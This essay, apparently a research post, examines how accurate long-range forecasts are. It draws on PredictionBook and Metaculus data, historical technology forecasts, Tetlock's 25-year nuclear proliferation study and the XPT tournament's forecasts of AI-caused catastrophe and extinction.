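The Brier score can improve at long horizons even if forecasters know less, because it depends on how often the events happen. If a share *p* of the events happen, a forecaster who always says *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*). Anna, who gave the base rate of 20% every time, therefore scored 0.16. The same method scores 0.25 if half of the events happen and 0.0475 if 5% of them do. The second score is about five times better, although the forecaster can't tell which events are more likely in either case.

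A crowd can lose all its skill at a longer horizon and still get a better Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose half of the short questions it answers resolve yes, but only 5% of the long ones do. On the short questions, it forecasts 80% half the time and 20% the other half, and these probabilities are accurate. Its Brier score is 0.16, 36% better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting the base rate. On the long questions, it knows only the base rate, so it forecasts 5% every time and scores 0.0475, less than a third of its score on the short questions.

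This can only happen if yes outcomes are rarer on long questions than on short ones. Yes outcomes aren't especially rare on Metaculus as a whole. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, tested a rule that always gave roughly the past share of yes outcomes in a question's category. It scored 0.247 across all questions and 0.248 on AI questions, about as bad as always saying 50%. A good score across the whole site therefore takes more than knowing how often each category's questions resolve yes, but the same may not be true of its longest questions.

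Long-range questions may also be easier because, as niplav suggests, they often concern things people have modelled well, such as population sizes, the climate or the movement of objects in space. Some systems are also easier to predict far ahead than a short way ahead. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, so it's hard to say where it will be in a second, but in an hour it will be hanging still.

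The economist Robin Hanson made a similar claim about advanced technology in 1994, in a passage that niplav quotes. He wrote that a future in which people copy human minds into computers looked clearer than the years leading up to it. Someone could likewise argue that AI doom is easier to predict than the path to it. The platform data can't test this, because good scores on questions about populations don't show that AI will settle into a predictable state.

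### Forecasters expected too much to happen

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied the same two platforms in 2021. His PredictionBook data contained 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 users on 14,033 questions, divided into four bands by horizon. The table also gives the score the forecasters would have expected if all their probabilities were correct. Overconfidence is the percentage by which every forecast would have had to move towards 50% to get the best score.

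| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 10.4% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 10.4% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 9.3% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 8.2% |

Longer-range forecasts scored better, but nearly all of the improvement came from forecasters giving more extreme probabilities. From the shortest horizon band to the longest, the actual score fell by 0.022 and the expected score by 0.020 (lower is better). Most of the extra extreme forecasts were low. Among the forecasts Dillon grouped to check calibration, about 27% of those with horizons under a year were below 10%, compared with 44% of those with horizons over five years. A larger share of the long-range questions were about things that probably wouldn't happen, so the base-rate effect probably contributed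 to the better scores.

Differences between forecasters don't seem to explain the pattern, because the mix of experienced and inexperienced users was similar at every horizon. Experienced users did score better. People who made a single forecast averaged 0.245, barely better than always saying 50%, while those who made more than 100 averaged 0.153. Dillon also checked whether practice helped. The busiest users scored 0.153 on their first 50 forecasts and 0.156 on their last 50, although they improved relative to other people who answered the same questions.

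Dillon's Metaculus data covered the community prediction on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions. Scores got slightly worse as the horizon lengthened, rising from 0.151 for horizons under a year to 0.167 and 0.169 in the two longer bands. The crowd was also underconfident at every horizon, so moving its forecasts further from 50% would have improved its scores.

On both Metaculus and PredictionBook, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap grew with the horizon. Metaculus forecasts were very well calibrated at horizons under a year, but at longer horizons they overestimated how often the outcome would be yes. This is consistent with the forecasts being underconfident, because most were below 50% and should have been even lower. On PredictionBook, both beginners and experienced users made the same error at horizons over a year, so a long record of short-range forecasts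 didn't prevent it.

Dillon estimated the size of the error on PredictionBook by fitting a simple correction to half of the forecasts from people who had made at least 25. For horizons under a year, the best correction to a forecast *p* was 0.94*p* − 0.015, which turns 50% into 45%. For horizons over five years, it was 0.86*p* − 0.11, which turns 50% into 32%. When he applied the corrections to the other half, the forecasts beyond one year still didn't look well calibrated to him, so he treated the formulas only as a rough guide to the direction of the error.

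One possible cause is that most questions ask whether a particular event will happen, and people give a plausible story too high a probability without checking how often such events occur. Dillon admitted that he was reluctant to go below 10% on a plausible event that still had a long time to happen. Some users avoided this error by asking about every possible outcome together, such as each range the oil price might fall in, and they usually made the probabilities add up to about 100%. Another possibility is that people fell back on 50% when they had no idea. Dillon found that 50% forecasts were less common at long horizons, which is weak evidence against this.

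Some of the growth with horizon could appear even if the forecasters had made no mistakes. A question about whether something will happen within six years can resolve yes as soon as it happens, but it usually can't resolve no until the six years are over. Suppose 100 such questions each have a correct forecast of 20%, and the 20 events are spread evenly over the six years. About 17 of them happen in the first five years, so those forecasts have horizons under five years. The other 83 forecasts have horizons over five years, and only about three of them, or 4%, resolve yes. The correct forecasts of 20% therefore look much too high in that group.

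Both studies measured horizons by when a question actually resolved, so they have this problem to some degree. But sorting by horizon can't create an excess of expected yes outcomes across all horizons combined, and Dillon found an excess even in the shortest band, where sorting should have the opposite effect. Forecasters probably did expect too many yes outcomes, but the long-horizon figures may exaggerate the excess.

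### Would this bias make doom forecasts too high?

If people overestimate the chance that a question will resolve yes, and do so more at long horizons, then a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 looks too high. A sceptic about doom could reasonably cite this as evidence, and it's one of the few findings about long horizons with a clear direction. But it doesn't show how much to lower a doom forecast.

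For horizons over five years, applying Dillon's correction directly turns any forecast below about 12.7% into a negative probability, which is impossible. AIRO's 12.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe would become −0.3%, and the human experts' 5% would become −6.6%. A straight line fitted to forecasts from 0% to 100% can describe the middle of the range reasonably well but fail at the bottom, where most doom forecasts are.

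The direction of the correction also depends on what caused the bias. If forecasters overestimate whatever counts as yes, their answers to *Will humans survive until 2100?* would put the chance of survival too high and the chance of doom too low. More likely, they overestimate change, since most of the questions asked whether something new would happen, and correcting for that would lower doom forecasts. But growth in AI capabilities is also change, and LEAP's forecasters have recently expected too little of it. A forecaster could expect too much change in the world in general and too little in AI, and PredictionBook's average over thousands of mixed questions doesn't show which error matters more for doom.

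### Confidence as the end date nears

Even if accuracy falls at long horizons, forecasts can stay calibrated as long as forecasters also become less confident. The best evidence that they do comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university research team that won a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 of the tournament's questions. IARPA tried to avoid events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, so rare events were less likely to make long-horizon questions look easy.

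Moore and colleagues compared the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely with how often such outcomes happened. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time. They were less accurate when a question's closing date was further away, but they were also less confident, and their confidence was always slightly higher than their accuracy. The average Brier score was 0.14 in the last week and 0.10 on the last day.

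If doom forecasters were like the tournament's forecasters, their probabilities could be well calibrated even if they knew little about 2100. That's hard to count on, because the tournament regularly scored its forecasters, and nobody can do that for forecasts of doom. Moore and colleagues suspected that this feedback was important. But their forecasters were well calibrated from the start and didn't improve with years of experience, so the role of feedback is uncertain. The tournament's questions stayed open for 114 days on average and 549 at most.

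Very confident forecasts were an exception. Outcomes that forecasters were certain of happened only 84% of the time, less often than outcomes they were 95% sure of. The least accurate of these confident forecasts came early in a question's life. A 1% chance of extinction is also a very confident forecast, since it implies a 99% chance of survival. On the Metaculus question about 5,000 survivors, which opened in 2024, every forecast made before about 2039 will also be early, falling in the first fifth of the question's life.

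This would suggest that low doom forecasts are too confident, the opposite of what Dillon's results suggest, but it's also weak evidence. IARPA chose its questions because they were hard to predict, so being 99% sure of an answer was bold in a way that being 99% sure a very rare event won't happen need not be.

Better forecasters can stay accurate over longer horizons. niplav quotes a finding from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The book also reports that in Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of political experts fell towards chance about five years out. Even if superforecasters kept this threefold advantage at every horizon, which nobody has shown, their accuracy would approach chance after about 15 years.

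### How far the data reach

Very few long-range questions on forecasting platforms can be scored yet. For each forecast horizon, the next table counts the yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved by early 2023 and had a forecast at least that far ahead of resolution. The scores are for the community prediction at that horizon.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Brier score | AI questions | Brier score |
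|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | – | – |

The score at five years is worse than a constant forecast of 50% would get, but it comes from only eight questions. If one 80% forecast had turned out right instead of wrong, the average would have improved by 0.075. The rows also don't separate the effect of forecasting earlier from differences between short and long questions, because a question that ran for six months appears in the first two rows and can't appear in the others. This may be why the score is better at three years than at one.

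On AI questions, the community prediction got steadily worse with horizon, and at one year it was no better than always forecasting 50%. But Metaculus's weighted aggregate got steadily better on the same questions. It scored 0.142 at one month, 0.119 at six months and 0.107 at one year, then 0.007 on the single question at three years (lower is better). The two methods combine the same users' forecasts but give opposite trends, and 13 questions are too few to tell which trend is real. The Open Philanthropy tournament found no loss of accuracy on AI questions that resolved about two years after closing, but that isn't enough to tell either.

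The number of five-year questions must have grown since 2023. But Metaculus only opened in 2015, so no forecast there can have been scored over more than about 11 years. PredictionBook is older, and Dillon had 1,369 forecasts from it with horizons over five years. Any user could write those questions and decide how they resolved, so they are a weaker test than a sample of that size would normally be.

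Waiting for more questions to resolve will be of limited help, because long forecasts tend to go wrong together. Dillon pointed out that the pandemic probably affected many forecasts made in 2015 on quite different topics. Hundreds of ten-year forecasts from the same year may be affected by the same few large surprises, so they provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent ones. A forecaster who learns the wrong lesson from them may need another ten years to find out. For longer horizons, the evidence has to come from older forecasts made outside the platforms, such as those Tetlock collected in the 1990s and scored 25 years later.

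## How have forecasts made decades ahead turned out?

People were forecasting the year 2000 long before Metaculus existed, and the target dates of many such forecasts have passed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched this older record for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser's main finding was that we can learn very little from these past forecasting exercises.

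### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts by some date between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Something like this arrived with the internet, but the decade in which it arrived depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

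Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers who tried to score this prediction found two sources of figures, but neither covered the year 2000 exactly, so they had to guess.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we often can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had been 50% sure, and so well calibrated, or 90% sure, and so badly overconfident. Verbal estimates are a poor substitute because they are vague. Open Philanthropy gives the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which US military chiefs told President Kennedy had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

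Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was difficult. Muehlhauser found almost no forecasting exercise that recorded what ordinary educated people expected at the time, or what a simple trend would have predicted. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since the organisers of even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked the results.

Open Philanthropy funded a new study of several hundred long-range forecasts, but the researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, even if it only described what would exist in a given year. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the researchers marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

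### The exercises that researchers have scored

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45 of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener were right that businesses would use computers widely, but wrong that people would be able to hibernate for months. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that they had expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. Their wording is ambiguous, but they separately listed less likely innovations, with chances of up to about 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 were likelier than that. Like PredictionBook's users, they expected too much to happen.

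Military forecasts seem to have done better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged their overall accuracy to be high. But Kott and Perconti made the task easier by leaving out vague predictions. They also removed the hedges, so that "possible, if the research succeeds" became "will be available". The 81 predictions described technologies the writers expected to see, so someone who predicted that every proposed technology would arrive would have scored just as well.

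An earlier study that Kott and Perconti summarise seems to show that forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. About 38% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% did at longer ones. This was despite the longer forecasts having more leeway. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the predicted time, so a five-year forecast could be off by a year and a half and a 20-year forecast by six years. However, the longer forecasts were also about different things, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers also removed horizons beyond 20 years as outliers, so the study can't show whether accuracy keeps falling after that.

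The cleanest of the old forecasting exercises, though one of the smallest, dates from 1981, when researchers described 18 developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Half of the predictions were negative, so the score doesn't come from predicting that everything would happen, and coin flips would do this well only about 5% of the time.

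Muehlhauser also looked up the scores behind Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. The drop was smaller than he had assumed. The experts' predictions explained roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes on forecasts of one or two years, and about 13% on longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. The drop was small partly because accuracy was already low on the shorter forecasts.

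### Tetlock's forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Some of Tetlock's forecasters also made 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. These forecasts were probabilities on questions with clear answers, and researchers can compare them with baselines, so they avoid most of the problems Muehlhauser described in his review.

Tetlock and colleagues questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if the country had carried out a test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. They spent about a minute on each country.

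The researchers classed people as specialists if they had worked on the topic. There were four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, along with nine specialists on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. India was only on the 1988 list, while Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so five of the 42 proliferation questions resolved yes within 25 years. Nine of the 40 border questions also resolved yes within 25 years.

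*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentators, measured how well the forecasters told future events from non-events. An official who used the specialists' five-year proliferation forecasts, and acted whenever one reached 30%, would have caught 82% of the events and raised false alarms on 4% of the non-events. A lower threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. The paper's measure is the *area under the curve*, or AUC, where the curve plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events that raise false alarms, for every possible threshold.

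The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen forecast about something that happened is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about something that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Perfect discrimination gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so a well-calibrated forecaster who halved every probability would become poorly calibrated but keep the same AUC.

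The next table gives the AUC and Brier scores. The base-rate rows show what someone would score if they knew in advance how many of the events would happen, but not which ones.

| Forecasts | Brier, 5 years | Brier, 10 years | Brier, 25 years | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
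| Proliferation: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Borders: specialists and generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | – | – |

The proliferation specialists distinguished likely from unlikely nuclear powers almost as well over 25 years as over five. Their Brier score at 25 years was half that of forecasts based on the base rate (lower is better). They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average chances of 71% to 75%, while the generalists gave 51% to 54%. They also gave lower chances than the generalists did to countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their worst miss was Iran, at 52%, and the generalists did little better, at 46%.

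Specialists and generalists were equally accurate in their forecasts about borders. Their advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third for five-year forecasts to about an eighth for 25-year forecasts.

This is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but the study was very small. Only one five-year proliferation question, the 1997 one about Pakistan, resolved yes. The 82% in the official's example means that nine of the 11 specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance. Even the 25-year figure of 0.97 depends on only three countries.

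The answer scale was also too coarse for rare events. Forecasters could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Such a scale could hide the entire disagreement on a doom question, because someone who thought an event had a 4% chance gave the same answer as someone who thought it practically impossible.

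Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. They attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

### Extending the decline to 2100

Tetlock and colleagues fitted straight lines to the Brier scores. For generalists, the scores on proliferation and borders both start at 0.03, then rise by 0.002 a year for proliferation and 0.005 a year for borders. If the lines continued, the scores would reach 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, after 110 years for proliferation and 44 years for borders. The year 2100 is 74 years away, which might suggest that a doom forecast for that year has some value if doom resembles proliferation, but none if it resembles border changes.

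A Brier score far below 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, does not show that forecasters could tell the countries apart. When few questions resolve yes, a forecaster can score well by knowing only the base rate. Someone who knew only that 12% of the proliferation questions would resolve yes within 25 years, and gave each one that probability, would have scored about 0.10.

Much of the slope also arises because more events happen as the years pass, which makes scores worse even if foresight doesn't fade. Between five and 25 years, the base-rate score on proliferation rose by 0.08, while the specialists' score rose by only 0.03. The lines also fit loosely, with horizon and expertise together explaining only 5% of the variation in scores on each topic.

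The researchers also fitted a curve in which the Brier score starts at 0 and slowly approaches 1. On this curve, the border forecasts become no better than a constant 50% just after 50 years, while the proliferation specialists are still well ahead of it after 100. But the upper limit is hard to justify, because a Brier score near 1 means being certain and wrong almost every time, and people who know nothing about the distant future have no reason to be so certain.

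As with niplav's curves for the forecasting platforms, the time it takes for scores to reach 0.25 depends on the shape of the curve. For the proliferation specialists, the straight line reaches 0.25 after 120 years. The other kind of curve, drawn through their average scores at five and 25 years, takes nearly 600 years. Those averages are rounded to two decimals, and the rounding alone could change that estimate to 200 years or to more than 4,000.

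### The chance of nuclear war

One question in the 1997 survey comes much closer to doom. Forecasters estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, against a military or civilian target, within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Nobody had done so since 1945, so they had little history to go on. The event is still much less extreme than extinction, since a single warhead on a battlefield would count and people would survive to score the forecasts.

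The table gives the average answers of the 11 proliferation specialists and the 23 generalists. The "constant risk" columns show the answers that each group's ten-year forecast implies if the risk stays the same over time.

| Horizon | Specialists | Specialists, constant risk | Generalists | Generalists, constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
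| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the specialists, who had given it lower probabilities, scored better on the first two horizons. That alone is weak evidence of skill, because the lowest forecasts always score best when the event doesn't happen. But the specialists had also scored better on proliferation, where they had to give high probabilities to the right countries.

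This test gives the transfer argument about as good a chance as one could hope for, because the same people had a good 25-year record on a closely related subject. Yet someone who ignored the generalists and trusted only the specialists would lower their estimate for the century only from 42% to 40%. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use the specialists' skill to reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097.

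The two groups were so small that their apparent agreement may not be real. Because answers varied so much, the true difference between their 100-year forecasts could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The specialists also disagreed widely among themselves, with a standard deviation of 32 points for the 100-year forecast. A reader who chose the group with the better record would still have to decide which of its members to believe.

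The forecasters' general views mattered more than their expertise. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile expected more war, and the link was stronger at longer horizons. Views on deterrence accounted for about 30% of the variation in forecasts at ten years and 59% at 100. The coarse scale may explain some of this increase, since it compressed most of the ten-year answers into a few values. Specialists and generalists had almost the same average view of deterrence, which may be why their 100-year forecasts were so close.

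### How risk adds up over a century

The constant-risk columns use the standard formula for compounding. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

An event with a 1% risk of happening each year has a 63% risk of happening at least once in a century. People overestimate this if they add the yearly risks, which gives 100%, and greatly underestimate it if they give the same 1% for any period.

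If the risk were the same in every decade, the specialists' 5% for the first decade would compound to 40% over the century, which is the figure they gave. The generalists' 13% would compound to 75%, but they gave 42%. For both of the generalists' answers to be right, the risk would have to drop from 13% to about 4% in each later decade. They probably gave too high a figure for the decade or too low a figure for the century, though some of them may have thought the years after 1997 were especially dangerous.

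Even the specialists were only roughly consistent. Their averages imply a risk of 4% to 5% per decade until 2022, nearly 9% per decade from 2022 to 2047, and about 3% per decade after that. They may have had reasons to expect a dangerous middle period, but the match at 100 years is partly a coincidence.

These are also group averages, which can look inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose 13 of the 23 generalists had said 0% for the decade and the other ten had said 30%, for an average of 13%. If each then compounded correctly, 13 would say 0% for the century and ten would say 97%, for an average of 42%, which is what the generalists gave. The real century answers were much less divided, so some generalists probably failed to compound, but the averages alone aren't enough to show it.

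Averaging may make the specialists look better than they were in the same way. Given the answer scale and how little their ten-year answers varied, about half of them must have said 0% and half 10%. Compounding each person's answer over the century and then averaging the results gives only about a third.

On the proliferation and border questions, the researchers could check whether each person's forecasts were consistent with one another. The 10- and 25-year forecasts differed by an average of eight percentage points from the five-year forecast compounded over the same period. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher didn't raise their longer-range forecasts enough. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these people stayed too close to their first number. For 1997 to 2022, the researchers reject the alternative explanation that the real risk changed over time.

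Anyone who first estimates the risk from AI over ten years and then over a century could make the same mistake. But for AI, the century estimate can reasonably be only slightly higher than the ten-year one. If most of the danger comes in the few years when machines overtake people, a civilisation that gets through those years safely may face little risk afterwards.

### One war would have reversed the ranking

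Tetlock and colleagues also worked out how the forecasters would have scored if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead on the proliferation questions was fairly robust. If Iran had built a bomb, the lead would have grown slightly, because the specialists had rated that risk higher than the other forecasters had. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed Iran, the specialists would still have been ahead, but by a smaller margin.

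A single war would have erased their lead in forecasting nuclear war. The next table shows each group's scores, averaged across the 10- and 25-year forecasts. Lower is better for both kinds of score.

| What happens | Brier, specialists | Brier, generalists | Log, specialists | Log, generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
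| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

Whatever the forecasters knew, the specialists would have scored worse if the event had happened, because they gave it lower probabilities. The researchers add that nobody knows whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war in 25 years. The specialists may have judged the risk better than the generalists, or both groups may have greatly underestimated it and been lucky.

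### What makes some things predictable decades ahead

The forecasts about proliferation and border changes had the same horizons and many of the same forecasters, so something about the subjects must explain the different results. In *What is predictable?*, a commentary on the study, Treisman (2024) proposes that the subjects differ in *causal regularity*, or how reliably the same causes lead to the same outcome. On this account, experts are most useful when a process is moderately regular, because everyone can forecast a very regular process and nobody can forecast a very irregular one.

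Nuclear proliferation fits the middle case. A country needs certain technology, enough money and leaders who want nuclear weapons, and a specialist can check for each of these. Borders change for too many reasons for a specialist to check, and an expert on separatists in Spain may know nothing about a border dispute in Africa. On this view, a long horizon isn't a problem in itself. Treisman's research suggests that the effect of economic growth on democracy is easier to predict over the long run than the short run.

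The idea is plausible but can easily become circular. If we call a subject regular because experts forecast it well, we can't then use its regularity to explain their success. To avoid this, someone would have to rate how regular each subject is before the results are in. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a tournament from 2024 to 2049 in which some non-experts get a checklist of the conditions for an event. The checklist should help them much more with proliferation than with borders.

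Other commentators looked at what the specialists knew. Solingen suggested that generalists relied too much on the theory that countries end up wanting their own bomb because they can't trust their allies forever. That theory would make Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia look like proliferation risks, and the generalists did rate all three higher than the specialists did. The specialists seem to have given more weight to domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of attack. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that people without technical knowledge underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon.

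Poast also objects to scoring such forecasts as simply right or wrong, because good theories yield conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Poast counts the forecast as quite accurate. It would be fairer to call it untested. A forecast of disaster if governments left AI unregulated would also be untested if they then regulated it.

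It's unclear where AI doom belongs on Treisman's scale. Building powerful AI takes chips, electricity and money, which specialists can track much as they track a weapons programme. But what happens afterwards depends on how new kinds of machines behave and how people respond, and there are no past cases from which to learn the regularities.

The record isn't encouraging even on the simpler question of when human-level AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, cites an analysis of 95 past predictions. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier ones that had already failed. This doesn't prove the experts wrong, since many of the predicted dates are still to come. But proliferation specialists' forecasts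 differed noticeably from everyone else's even before anyone could score them, unlike the AI experts' predictions in this analysis.

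## Do the most accurate short-run forecasters agree about doom?

Tetlock's 1997 group had only 34 people, and its specialists had the better record but gave nearly the same 100-year chance of nuclear war as everyone else. The XPT allows a larger test, this time on AI. Its 169 participants forecast both the chance of human extinction by 2100 and developments due within a few years. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the near-term questions and check whether the people who did best on them held any particular view of doom.

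### Who took part and what they did

The participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Hadshar's overview of the AI results, written jointly with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but another of the institute's posts gives the reverse. There must have been 89 superforecasters, because 88 answered the questions about AI risk. Only about 30 AI experts answered those questions, so the experts' doom forecasts come from a much smaller group.

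Neither group was a random sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited figures showing that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. If so, the tournament missed people at both extremes.

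The XPT ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the institute merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results, reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

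Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. The institute paid cash prizes to people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. On questions about years after 2030, it also rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. These payments encouraged people to think hard about 2100, but none depended on whether their forecasts for that year proved correct.

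### The doom forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| AI-caused event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
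| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Nuclear experts also gave extinction from nuclear war a higher probability than superforecasters did, 0.5% against 0.07%. But the two groups gave almost identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Karger took this to mean that experts don't just give higher numbers for everything. The groups disagreed only on the risks that had no historical record to work from.

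Four months of debate changed little. In the first stage, the median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were 6% for AI experts and 0.5% for superforecasters, a gap of 5.5 percentage points that later narrowed to 2.6. Karger put little weight even on this narrowing, because news during those months could have moved the experts. He recalled exchanges in which an expert relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further.

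The format may have been partly to blame. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Another wanted to set up calls because comment threads seemed unsuited to such complicated subjects. So the XPT is weak evidence that argument can't bring the two sides together, but it left a wide range of doom forecasts to compare with the accuracy scores.

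### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, analyzed the 38 questions, which covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. It found that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The next table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
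|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four, as they had in a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress in that contest by more than any other group. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

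Unlike the AI forecasts, forecasts about climate technology predicted too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

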